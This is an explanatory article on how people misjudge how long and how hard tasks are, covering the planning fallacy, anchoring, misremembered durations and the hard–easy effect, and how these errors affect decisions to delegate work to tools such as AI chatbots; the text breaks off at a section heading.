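# Misjudging how long and how hard tasks are, and what it does to decisions to delegate

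## What does it mean to misjudge a task's length or difficulty?

A person misjudges a task when it takes more or less time or effort than they expected. Psychologists, project planners and software engineers have studied such errors for decades. The errors also affect a small decision that people make very often, which is whether to do a task themselves or hand it to a tool such as a calculator, a phone reminder, a forecasting algorithm or an AI chatbot. That decision depends partly on two guesses, how long the task would take by hand and how long it would take with the tool, and either guess can be wrong even if the other is right.

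Suppose an office worker needs a one-page summary of a 40-page document. She expects that reading the document and writing the summary herself would take 60 minutes, and that having a chatbot write it and editing the result would take 15. She picks the chatbot, expecting to save 45 minutes. But the first draft leaves out the section her manager cares about, so she goes back to the document to see what else is missing, and the job takes her 50 minutes. Writing the summary herself would have taken 70. She misjudged both times and saved 20 minutes, less than half of what she expected, but she still chose the faster method.

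### The estimates behind the choice

The worker's *own time* is how long she needs for the task without the tool, here 70 minutes. Her *assisted time* is how long she spends on the same task with the tool, here 50 minutes. This includes instructing the tool, waiting for it, and checking and repairing the result. The *time saving* is own time minus assisted time, which is negative when the tool slows her down.

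Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, split the assisted time with a chatbot into three parts:

$$t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R$$

Here $t_P$ is the time the person takes to write the prompt (the instruction to the chatbot), $t_M$ is the time the model takes to generate its answer, and $t_R$ is the time the person takes to read and process that answer. A forecast of assisted time can be wrong about any of them. How fast text appears on the screen is easy to notice, but it only affects $t_M$. In the example, the worker underestimated $t_R$, allowing time to read one page but ending up reading a good part of forty.

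A time saving can be a prediction, a measurement or a recollection, and the three need not agree. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, use the name *speedup illusion* for the case where the predicted saving from AI exceeds the actual one:

$$\hat{t}_H - \hat{t}_A > t_H - t_A$$

The subscript $H$ stands for the human working alone, $A$ stands for the human with AI, and a hat marks a prediction. For the office worker, the inequality is 45 > 20, so she is under the illusion even though the chatbot saved her time. The same researchers define an *offloading illusion* the same way, but with ratings of mental effort instead of minutes.

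The right-hand side of that inequality is hard to observe for any one person. Once the worker has written a summary with the chatbot, nobody can time her writing the same summary afresh, because she now knows the document. We know the 70 minutes above only because the example is invented. Yu and colleagues therefore use group averages, with some people doing a task alone and others doing it with AI.

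Besides time, the worker considers how much effort each route will take, since an hour of close reading may tire her more than an hour of correcting a draft. She also has some view of how likely the tool is to succeed, which affects how long she should expect the assisted route to take. Suppose her 15-minute estimate assumes a usable summary, but one chatbot summary in five is so poor that she throws it away and does the whole job by hand, which she expects to take 60 minutes. Her assisted time then averages 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, nearly double her estimate. The comparison should also include the chance that she botches the summary when working unaided.

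Few people work out a task's length or difficulty on paper. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe the mental processes behind such judgements as largely unconscious, and suspect that people make most of their daily time predictions without noticing. An "estimate" in this field can be a figure in a project plan or a vague sense that something won't take long.

### Signed error, absolute error and calibration

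The simplest measure of a misjudged time is the predicted time minus the actual time. The average of these differences over many tasks is the *signed error*, or *bias*, which is positive when predictions are too long on average and negative when they are too short. The average of the differences with their plus and minus signs removed is the *absolute error*.

Average bias and average error can be very different. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of two projects, one with a time prediction 10% too high and the other 10% too low. The average bias is 0%, because the errors cancel, while the average error is 10%. If both projects take an hour, the predictions were 66 and 54 minutes. But errors that cancel in percentages may not cancel in minutes. If the predictions are 11 minutes for a ten-minute task and nine hours for a ten-hour task, the average percentage bias is also zero, but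 a schedule based on them would run 59 minutes over.

Bias is in principle easier to correct than other kinds of error. Someone whose predictions are always 20% too low can multiply them by 1.25 and be right every time. This kind of correction doesn't work for predictions with no bias but a large absolute error, because the next one could be too high or too low.

Both measures require knowing what the prediction meant, which is often unclear. "Half an hour" might be the best case, the most likely case or a promise with some slack in it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with an imaginary record of 1,000 drives to work. The most common driving time is about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives take that long or less. The median, which half the drives don't exceed, is about 37 minutes, and the mean is about 40 because a few very slow drives raise it. A driver who wants to be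 90% sure of arriving on time has to allow 55 minutes. All of these are defensible answers to "how long is your commute?", so an apparent 25-minute error may come from two people using the same phrase for different points in the same distribution.

Stating a probability removes the ambiguity and allows *calibration* to be used in its strict sense. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their statements that prove true equals the probability they gave. If the office worker often says she is 80% sure of finishing within the hour, she is well calibrated if she does so 80% of the time, overconfident if 70%, and underconfident if 95%. One late finish shows very little, since she expected to be late 20% of the time. The definition also covers forecasts of a quantity. For each repair, a mechanic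 might name a number of hours and give the job a 25% chance of taking less time than that. If the mechanic is calibrated, a quarter of the repairs will.

In the loose sense, calibration means accuracy and involves no probabilities. Yu and colleagues call someone who predicts completion time accurately well calibrated about it, and in *The efficiency-gain illusion* they describe calibration as an accurate mental model of both one's own capabilities and the tool's. This sense is closer to what a person needs when choosing between two ways of doing a task. Someone who is 80% sure that a summary will take between ten minutes and three hours may be perfectly calibrated in the strict sense, but that range is too wide to help them choose.

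The loose sense of "well calibrated" can mislead when researchers apply it to groups. If the average prediction matches the average outcome, the group has little bias, but its members may still be far off in both directions. "People are well calibrated" can therefore describe a group whose average signed error is small but whose average absolute error is large.

### Working time, elapsed time and remembered time

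A colleague who says on Monday morning that a report needs "two hours" and delivers it on Wednesday afternoon may have estimated the work correctly. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) separates performance time, the time a person spends working on the task, from completion time, the point at which the task is finished. A plainer term for performance time is *working time*, and *elapsed time* is the time from the start (or from the prediction) to the finish. Elapsed time also includes things unrelated to the task, such as interruptions, competing jobs and procrastination. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take while knowing that similar tasks took longer, is mainly a claim about when people finish.

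Tools can widen the gap between working time and elapsed time. If an AI system takes 20 minutes to work through a long document while the worker answers her mail, those 20 minutes add to the elapsed time but not to her working time on the task. If she watches the screen instead, they add to both. A comparison of own time with assisted time must therefore use the same measure for both. Working time is the natural measure of what a tool saves a person, though someone with a deadline in an hour will reasonably care about elapsed time.

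Predicting how long a task will take also differs from recalling how long it took. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, point out that research on past durations has concentrated on attention and memory, while research on future durations has concentrated on making forecasts more accurate. A recollection is still an estimate, and it can be wrong even about a task that ended a minute ago. It may also depend on how the question is asked and whether people knew it was coming. Roy and colleagues did not tell their participants beforehand that they would be asked about duration, because people who know this can judge time differently.

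The distinction matters for claims about AI. When someone reports that a chatbot "saved me an hour last week", they are recalling how long the work took with the chatbot, perhaps inaccurately, and subtracting that from an estimate of how long it would have taken without it. That estimate is still a guess after the work is finished, because they never did the same work unaided.

### Three meanings of difficulty

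Calling a task hard can mean that it takes a long time, that the person is likely to fail at it, or that it demands a lot of effort. The three often rise together, which is probably why people rarely separate them in everyday speech. Yu and colleagues built easy and difficult versions of their tasks, such as "name one Olympic medalist" and "name ten Olympic medalists". They describe the versions as differing in the cognitive effort required, but naming ten medalists also takes more time and gives people more chances to get stuck.

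In other tasks, time, the chance of failure and effort don't rise together. Addressing 200 envelopes takes an afternoon, but almost nobody fails at it or has to think hard. Guessing a forgotten four-digit code within three attempts takes seconds and little effort, but it nearly always fails. Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head takes a minute but feels like work throughout. The three can differ because they depend on different things. Time depends on the number of steps and how long each one lasts. The chance of failure depends on whether the person has the knowledge, skill or luck that the steps require. Effort depends on how heavily each step taxes attention and memory, and on the person's state, so the same page of arithmetic can feel harder at the end of the day.

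Records can show how long a task took and whether it succeeded, but researchers have to ask people how much effort it felt like, usually with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Yu and colleagues used a five-question version, which covers how mentally demanding the task was, how rushed the person felt, how successful they felt, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, discouraged or stressed they were. The average of the answers serves as a score for *perceived effort*, though it also partly reflects time and success because it includes the questions about feeling rushed and feeling successful.

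All three meanings, and mistaken beliefs about them, can matter to someone considering a tool. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* treats high mental demand, poor unaided performance and the mere belief that a task is difficult as separate influences on whether adults turn to outside help. A task's difficulty for a person is also a poor guide to its difficulty for the tool. For a pocket calculator, 17 × 24 is no harder than 2 × 2, while a chatbot may write a fluent summary of the 40 pages but miss the point that any colleague would have put first.

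### Delegation, offloading and the two ways to get it wrong

Delegating to a tool means letting it do all or part of a task that the person would otherwise do. Cognitive offloading is a related idea from psychology. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so as to reduce the mental demand. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) also gives the example of setting a reminder instead of relying on memory.

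An action can reduce mental work, delegate a task, or do both. Tilting one's head reduces mental work without delegating anything, loading a dishwasher delegates a job that took little thought to begin with, and asking a chatbot for a summary does both.

*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Risko and Gilbert's account of the choice to delegate. A person starts with beliefs and memories about the task and the aid, such as "it helped with my last essay" or "it made up a source". They compare their own ability with what the aid offers, then choose to work alone, share the work or hand it over. They then revise their beliefs in light of the outcome. An error in the comparison can therefore affect later decisions, particularly if the person never finds out how much time and effort the other option would have taken.

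A person should delegate a task when doing it alone would take more time and effort than using the tool. *Over-delegation* is handing over a task that would have taken less time and effort to do oneself, and *under-delegation* is keeping one that would have taken less to hand over. If the office worker were a fast reader who could have written the summary in 40 minutes, her 50 minutes with the chatbot would have been over-delegation, at least if time were all she cared about. A colleague who adds up a long column of figures by hand because he thinks a spreadsheet would take too long to set up may be under-delegating. The right choice depends on the difference between the two options, so a wrong estimate of either one does harm only when it changes which option seems to take less time and effort.

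How often somebody uses a tool doesn't determine whether either label applies. Fan and colleagues note that handing over a low-value, one-off task can be a sensible use of limited mental resources, but that doing so becomes a worry when the task was meant to teach something. A student who gives the 40 pages to a chatbot may save an hour and lose the practice the assignment was meant to provide. Judging whether someone delegates too much also requires looking at a run of similar tasks, because a single bad outcome can follow a reasonable choice. If a tool fails one time in five and is much quicker the other four, using it was reasonable even on the occasion it failed and lost the person time.

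## Do people underestimate how long their tasks take, and why?

People often finish tasks later than they expected, and large projects tend to need more work than planned. Researchers have found no general tendency to underestimate how long short tasks take. People misjudge those in both directions, and often overestimate the very shortest ones. Someone deciding whether to use a tool is therefore not always too optimistic about doing the work themselves, since the task could be a two-minute calculation or a month of programming.

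### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that became a journal article in 1979. They distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. A publisher who wants to predict the sales of a novel can consider its author, style and plot, or can look up how many copies such novels usually sell. Predicting from the details of the case is now called the *inside view*, and predicting from the record of similar cases is called the *outside view*. Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners take the inside view, thinking through the steps of the task and neglecting how long such tasks have usually taken.

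This makes estimates too short, and not merely inaccurate, because a plan normally describes the task going smoothly. Each thing that could go wrong is unlikely, so leaving it out of the plan seems reasonable. But there are many such things. If a building project faces ten independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one of them delays the work is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

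A planner can be right that each mishap is unlikely and still have a 40% chance of finishing late. Planners who know this often add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because the revised estimate stays too close to the original.

They also suggested that people are more likely to take the inside view when a task seems unique, and that a task can seem unique simply because they know it in detail. The wording of the question matters too. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop may add up the costs of its components, while one asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to remember other products that went over budget.

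Kahneman and Tversky had little direct evidence for the planning fallacy. They cited a study of engineers who misjudged how long power-station repairs would take, and remarked that scientists and writers are notorious for missing their own schedules. They accepted that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

### Students who finished later than they predicted

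*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) provides better evidence, from five studies with university students. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students completing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. The interviewer also asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and slightly fewer than half of the students finished within even their own worst-case estimate.

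The next three studies used smaller tasks. The last row of the table covers only the students whose thinking the researchers did not try to influence.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| University task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
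| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

Some of these averages leave out students who had not finished when the researchers stopped collecting data, so they understate how late the students were.

Students in the thesis study finished an average of 21.6 days later than they predicted. The average absolute error was 22.6 days, so hardly anyone can have finished much earlier than predicted. Students who predicted later dates still tended to submit later, with a correlation of 0.77.

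The second study asked 104 students to name two tasks that they meant to finish within a week, such as an essay and a bicycle repair. On average they were 74% sure of finishing the university task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Their confidence suggests that they were giving sincere predictions and not just hopes. A wish to impress the researchers doesn't seem to explain the optimism either, because half of the students knew that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions, and they were as optimistic as the rest.

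All of these studies asked about elapsed time, not working time. The computer assignment took about an hour, but the students expected to finish it in five or six days and took nearly seven. They may have judged the hour of work accurately and misjudged only when they would do it. Deadlines strongly influenced when they did it. In the second study, 62 students had a deadline for their university task, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. These results are strong evidence that people misjudge elapsed time, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge working time.

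### What people think about while predicting

To test whether people take the inside view, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, such as which day to start typing. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well.

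When asked, most of the students could recall a project they had finished late, but they gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for a friend's. This could help explain why people who know they are often late still believe their next prediction. Someone who blames last month's late essay on a broken printer has no reason to expect the next essay to be late.

The recordings cannot show that thinking about plans caused the optimism, and students who finished on time had not mentioned the past significantly more often than those who finished late. The fourth study therefore varied what people thought about before predicting. 123 students predicted when they would finish the computer assignment, which was due in either one or two weeks. One group predicted without any preparation. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such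 assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen.

Recalling the past made little difference by itself. The students in the second group remembered that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, yet they predicted that they would finish several days before it. They underestimated by 1.0 day on average, close to the 1.3 days in the group without preparation. In the third group, 60% finished by the predicted time, and the average bias was only 0.1 days because more students were too pessimistic and their errors cancelled those of the optimists. Their predictions were no more accurate, with an average absolute error of 1.9 days, against 1.8 without preparation.

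This supports the idea that people neglect their own record unless something forces them to apply it. But Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that describing any less favourable course of events might have reduced the bias just as much, whether or not it came from the student's past.

### No general bias across tasks

The evidence on whether people underestimate how long their tasks take is mixed. Wiese and colleagues describe underestimation as common, the usual view among planning fallacy researchers. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed studies in which people predicted how long their work would take, and found that the average absolute error was typically 20–30%. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's later book reports no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism across all the tasks and projects. People even tended to overestimate when running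 late would have bad consequences, such as angry customers waiting for their food.

An error of 20–30% would be respectable for an innovative construction project but poor for a walk to the bus stop that someone takes every morning. The large errors came mainly from people with little experience of the kind of work they were predicting.

Even in software development, which is notorious for overruns, estimates were not generally too optimistic. Small tasks dominated the data, and the estimates for those were unbiased or too high. But among projects of at least 100 work hours, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found a median overrun of about 20%.

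### Why short laboratory tasks and long projects differ

Laboratory results that show no bias are poor evidence that people judge long tasks well, because little can go wrong in a five-minute laboratory task. The materials are on the table, nobody interrupts, and the researcher has chosen something that everyone can finish. Someone assembling a wardrobe at home may find that the screws don't fit, or that a friend who came to help slows the work down. A long project also has more steps to forget when estimating.

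Overruns can also be much larger than underruns. A two-hour job can run six hours over, but it can't finish more than two hours early. A person who correctly names the most likely time for every job will still run over in total, as the commuter in the earlier example would. Extreme overruns are also easier to remember, which may make people seem more optimistic than they are. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen add that people are more likely to start tasks they have underestimated, whereas participants in an experiment do every task they get.

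People also underestimate how much time coordination adds when several of them work on a project. In one of the experiments in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book, teams of two and four people built with Lego, and the researchers added up the time all members spent. The pairs predicted 23 minutes of work and needed 36. The teams of four predicted 30 minutes and needed 53, so they had allowed for some extra coordination but far too little.

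Official estimates for large projects may be low on purpose, because a low figure helps to win approval. A Norwegian study of 31 large road projects found that the average cost overrun was 0% against the budgets set when the projects started, but 53% against the figures parliament saw when it decided whether to build the roads. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen don't think anyone has shown that deception is the main cause of such overruns, since honest misjudgement can look the same from outside. Deliberate understatement probably matters less when someone is deciding privately whether to delegate a task, because they have nobody to persuade.

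### Do people underestimate larger tasks more?

Overruns on big projects suggest that people underestimate large tasks more than small ones, but chance variation in the recorded times can produce the same pattern. An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher fixes the size of the task in advance. In one experiment, people estimated how long they would take to count the sheets in stacks of paper of different sizes, and they were more optimistic about the larger stacks.

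Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people tended to overestimate tasks that took less than about two minutes and underestimate longer ones, in both their predictions and their memories. The tasks lasted between one and 15 minutes. Psychologists have known since 1868 that people remember short durations as too long and long ones as too short, a pattern called Vierordt's law. Roy and Christenfeld extended this finding to predictions.

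Two minutes is unlikely to be a fixed boundary, since what people treat as long depends on what else they have been judging. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle and then tried to reproduce how long it had lasted by pressing a key. In the first week the durations ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds, and people made the 847-millisecond interval too short. A week later the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and the same people made the 847-millisecond interval too long. Both times, their judgements moved towards the middle of the range.

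That can be a sensible way to guess, because people who are unsure about a task will be more accurate on average if they stay close to the usual time for similar tasks, even though they will underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones. The controlled experiments all used small tasks, some lasting less than a second, so it is unclear how much of the overrun on a project lasting months comes from this effect.

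### Misremembered durations

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people have a useful record of past tasks but fail to use it. In *Underestimating the duration of future events*, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do consult their memories, but the memories are wrong. Someone who remembers a 40-minute job as taking 30 minutes will expect the next one to take 30 minutes too.

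If people underestimate because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were, they should be most optimistic about tasks they know well. The other explanation, that they ignore their record, gives no obvious reason for optimism to grow with experience. Two experiments in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book fit the memory explanation. In the first, piano players predicted how long they would take to play pieces from their own sheet music. They overestimated by 48% for pieces they had learned recently and by 11% for pieces they knew well, but underestimated by 19% for pieces they knew extremely well. The pattern held for both beginners and players with an average of 11 years' experience.

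In the second, people folded one, three or nine paper rabbits and then predicted how long three more would take. Those who had made only one tended to overestimate the time, those who had made three underestimated it, and those who had made nine underestimated it even more. One possible reason is that practice joins the separate steps of a task into fewer, larger units, so there is less to remember and the task seems shorter.

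Experienced participants were more optimistic on average, but their estimates were also closer to the right answer because beginners' guesses varied so much. None of the paper folders found out how long they had taken. So neither experiment shows that experience makes people worse at estimating. In professional software work, where the steps are less predictable, relevant experience seems to help people notice more of the work a project will need, which makes their estimates higher and more realistic.

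In a more direct test, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) replaced the faulty memory with a measured time. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* reports that they told students how long an earlier, similar task had taken them, then asked them to predict how long they would take to count paper or write an essay. Predictions became more accurate, and a third experiment gave the same result. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply ignore the past when they predict, since the students used the information once it was correct.

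Griffin and Buehler, who study the planning fallacy, responded to the memory account in 2005, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied with *The broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy*. As that title suggests, the explanations are compatible. Faulty memory doesn't explain the computer assignment, where students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. If anything, those memories were too pessimistic for this assignment, and the students still predicted an earlier date than their memories implied. Faulty memory better explains errors on short, repeated laboratory tasks, where people aren't interrupted and can't put off starting. Misremembered durations may therefore matter more when people estimate working time, while neglect of the past may matter more when they estimate a finish date.

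### Numbers that people hear before estimating

People's estimates also move towards numbers they have just encountered, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In the best-known demonstration, participants spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65.

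Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a similar experiment with software professionals, who all estimated the same programming task. The researchers told one group that the customer expected it to take 800 hours, another 40 hours and a third 4 hours, and told all three to disregard this when estimating. A control group heard nothing about the customer's expectation.

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
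|---|---|
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| None given | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

The highest median estimate is five times the lowest, for identical work. Four hours was an absurd figure for this task, yet it lowered the estimates more than the more plausible 40 hours did. Software professionals who have heard a customer's expectation usually say it influenced them only a little or not at all. Since people don't notice the influence, they are unlikely to correct for it.

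The description of a task can also change how long people expect it to take. Professionals gave much lower estimates for a programming task when researchers called it a "minor extension" than when they called it the development of new functionality. In another experiment, one group read a short specification for a photo application, and the other read the same specification plus several paragraphs about the dating company that wanted it. The extra text contained nothing useful for the programming, but the median estimate was 90 hours in the group that read it and 66 in the group that didn't.

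The effect is probably weaker outside the laboratory, but it doesn't disappear. In a field experiment, researchers paid software companies for a second opinion on how much work a project would take, and included different anchors in the project descriptions. The most influential anchor was a request to finish within three weeks, which lowered the companies' estimates. A tight schedule should have raised them, because it requires a larger team and therefore more coordination.

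Anchoring has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. People may start from the number and stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems reasonable. A low number may also bring quick and easy solutions to mind. Or people may assume that whoever mentioned the number had a reason for it, although this can't fully explain anchoring when the number comes from a wheel of fortune.

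### The estimate that came just before

A person's previous estimate can act as an anchor for the next one. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked two groups of software professionals to estimate the same medium-sized task. The median estimate was 195 hours in the group that had just estimated a large task and 95 hours in the group that had just estimated a small one.

This could affect choices about tools, because a person who compares two ways of doing a job makes two estimates in quick succession. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 with a tool. If thinking about the 60 minutes first raises the second estimate to 30, the predicted saving falls from 40 minutes to 30. The tendency to pull estimates of long and short durations towards the middle would also narrow the gap. On its own, each effect would make a time-saving tool look less useful than it is. However, the experiments above didn't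 test choices between methods, and other errors may well be larger.

### Asking how much fits into a given time

Most of the estimates so far are of how long a task will take. People also estimate how much they can do in the time they have, such as how much they can finish before lunch or whether they can write another email before leaving. When time is short and there is a lot to do, these estimates are more optimistic than estimates of how long the work will take.

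In one study, people were given a list of either six or 12 errands and either two or four hours to run them. Those with 12 errands and two hours were the most optimistic, thinking they could complete errands that would really have taken about five hours. In related research that Buehler and colleagues mention, people kept overestimating how much they could get done in a given period even after repeated evidence that they had been wrong.

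Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found the same with reading and IT projects. Students thought they could read four pages in five minutes but only ten pages in half an hour, which is less than half as fast. IT professionals thought they could complete about 20% of a project in 20 work hours and 50% of it in 100. At the first rate the whole project would take 100 hours, and at the second, 200.

This way of asking can also lead to good predictions. Some software teams decide how much to take on each week by counting how many items they finished in recent weeks, and their forecasts are fairly accurate. They start from a record of past work, which the people planning errands or reading did not have in front of them.

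### Wishful thinking and the view from outside

People may also underestimate because they want a task to be quick. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) cites a study in which taxpayers who expected a refund predicted that they would complete their tax forms sooner than those who didn't, but submitted them no earlier. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people benefit from this kind of optimism because expecting an easy task is pleasant, and the pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model predicts that rewarding accurate forecasts should reduce the bias and that rewarding speed should make it worse, and results from earlier experiments agree. These predictions are consistent with Kahneman and Tversky's remark that penalties don't always prevent underestimation, since a reward for accuracy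 can weaken the bias without removing it.

If wishes or personal involvement were the main cause, observers should make less biased predictions. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their fifth study with 123 new students, each of whom read about one of the students who had done the computer assignment without any preparation. The observers saw that student's deadline and prediction, along with the student's plans, record with similar work, or both. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students themselves had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8.

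The observers were thus too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. They were no more accurate, with an average absolute error of 2.7 days against 1.8 for the students doing the work, though that difference could be due to chance. Almost half of the observers mentioned the other student's past, compared with only 2% of the students doing the assignment. Even observers who knew only the plans were more pessimistic than the planners, and more than half of them mentioned something that might go wrong.

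Other comparisons have mostly found less of a difference. Of five earlier studies that Roy and colleagues review, including this one, two found that people doing a task were more optimistic than observers, and three found no difference in bias. Many of those observers had to imagine a hypothetical person or rely on limited written information, so Roy and colleagues seated each of 108 pairs of students together at a table and tossed a coin to decide who would do a task while the other watched. The task was either counting out 250 sheets of paper or circling the spelling mistakes in a one-page story. Some pairs estimated the time beforehand and others afterwards.

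The people doing the tasks and the people watching them both tended to underestimate the counting task and overestimate the spelling task. The counting took a median of 6.8 minutes, and the median estimate was five. The spelling task took 3.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 4.1. Since the watchers made the same mistakes, the direction of the error seems to depend more on the task than on any wish to have finished quickly. Roy and colleagues attribute it to how much there is to remember about each task.

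Observers are sometimes more optimistic than the people doing the task. In the Lego study, students from another university also predicted how much total work the teams would need. They expected a team of four to need less than a pair because they thought about the benefits of cooperation and overlooked the effort of coordinating people. The larger teams would have overrun these predictions by an average of 140%. In one of the studies that Roy and colleagues review, experienced people also underestimated how long a novice would need for a mobile-phone or Lego task, and remembered their own first attempt as shorter than it had been.

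An observer is probably most useful for predicting when somebody will finish, because people take a history of missed dates more seriously when it is someone else's. For predicting working time, knowing the job may matter more than being detached from it. In another study in that review, software professionals who were going to take part in a project predicted its completion more accurately than those who were not.

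## How well do people judge how hard a task is?

People are usually right about which of two tasks is harder for them, but they tend to underestimate the difference. They overrate their performance on hard tasks and underrate it on easy ones. They know less about what is hard for other people. A task's difficulty for a person is also only a rough guide to whether an AI system can do it.

### The cues people use

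People can't observe the difficulty of a task they haven't started, so they judge it from cues such as whether they have done anything like it before, how easily they understand the description, and how long the description is. These cues are often informative, but each can mislead.

Familiarity is probably the best of the three. Somebody who has filled in ten tax returns knows where they got stuck before. But people can know a subject well without knowing the task, and a person who has read hundreds of novels may still have little idea how hard it is to write one. A lot of practice can also make a task seem shorter than it is, as it did for the piano players with the pieces they knew extremely well.

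Instructions that are hard to read can make a task seem harder than it is, because people notice the difficulty without noticing its source. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *If It's Hard to Read, It's Hard to Do*, gave students the same instructions for an exercise routine in either a plain typeface or one that imitated brush strokes. Students who read the plain version expected the routine to take 8.2 minutes, while those who read the brush-stroke version expected 15.1. Confusing instructions often do make a job harder, but these differed only in typeface.

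A longer description can make a task seem bigger even when the extra text is irrelevant. Programmers' estimates for the photo application rose after they read about the dating company that wanted it. A short description can also hide a lot of work. "Find out why the website is slow" is only seven words, but the task could take a week, while 12 pages of instructions for a bookcase may take an hour to follow.

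Once people start a task, they have better evidence of how hard it is, because they can see how often they get stuck and how much is left. But working without difficulty doesn't always mean they have succeeded. Someone who has misunderstood a question on a form can fill in the rest without hesitating and feel that it went well.

### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists call the tendency to overrate oneself on hard tasks and underrate oneself on easy ones the *hard–easy effect*. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, measured it with 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard one on each of six topics. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated the probability that they had got each score from 0 to 10. They earned more money if these probabilities were accurate.

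| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

The students clearly knew which quizzes were hard. Their scores on the easy and hard quizzes differed by 8.15 points, and their estimates of those scores differed by 7.14. The errors were small in absolute terms, but on the hard quizzes the students thought they had answered about twice as many questions correctly as they had. Such an overestimate could matter to someone deciding whether a difficult job is worth attempting.

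If people overrated themselves out of vanity, they should have done so on the easy quizzes too. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about how well they did, and sensibly combine it with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to score 5 and comes out of the quiz with the impression that she scored 9. She knows such impressions are unreliable, and that there may have been trick questions, so she settles on a number between the two:

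$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{expected score} + (1 - w) \times \text{impression}$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. If her uncertainty about the score before the quiz has variance $v_X$, and the random error in her impression has variance $v_E$, then under the usual assumption of normal distributions Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence) gives

$$w = \frac{v_E}{v_X + v_E}$$

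The less reliable her impression, the more she should rely on what she expected. If $w$ is a quarter, an impression of 9 leads to an estimate of 8, and an impression of 1 to an estimate of 2. If her impressions are right on average, she will underrate herself by a point on the easy quiz and overrate herself by a point on the hard one, even though her reasoning is sound.

"Hard" here means harder than the person expected. The same quiz could lead people who expected an easier one to overestimate their scores and people who expected a harder one to underestimate them. Moore and Healy's explanation only requires estimates to fall between the expectation and the evidence; they don't claim that people apply Bayes' rule exactly. The explanation also fits the finding that people overestimate how long very short tasks take, since people who expect an easy task to take longer than it does are underrating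 their performance.

Practice seems unlikely to cure the effect. In one experiment, students received their scores after every quiz, but their errors didn't shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. Telling people to be less confident on hard tasks would not help much either, because they would first have to know that the task was harder than they thought.

### How much of the effect is regression to the mean?

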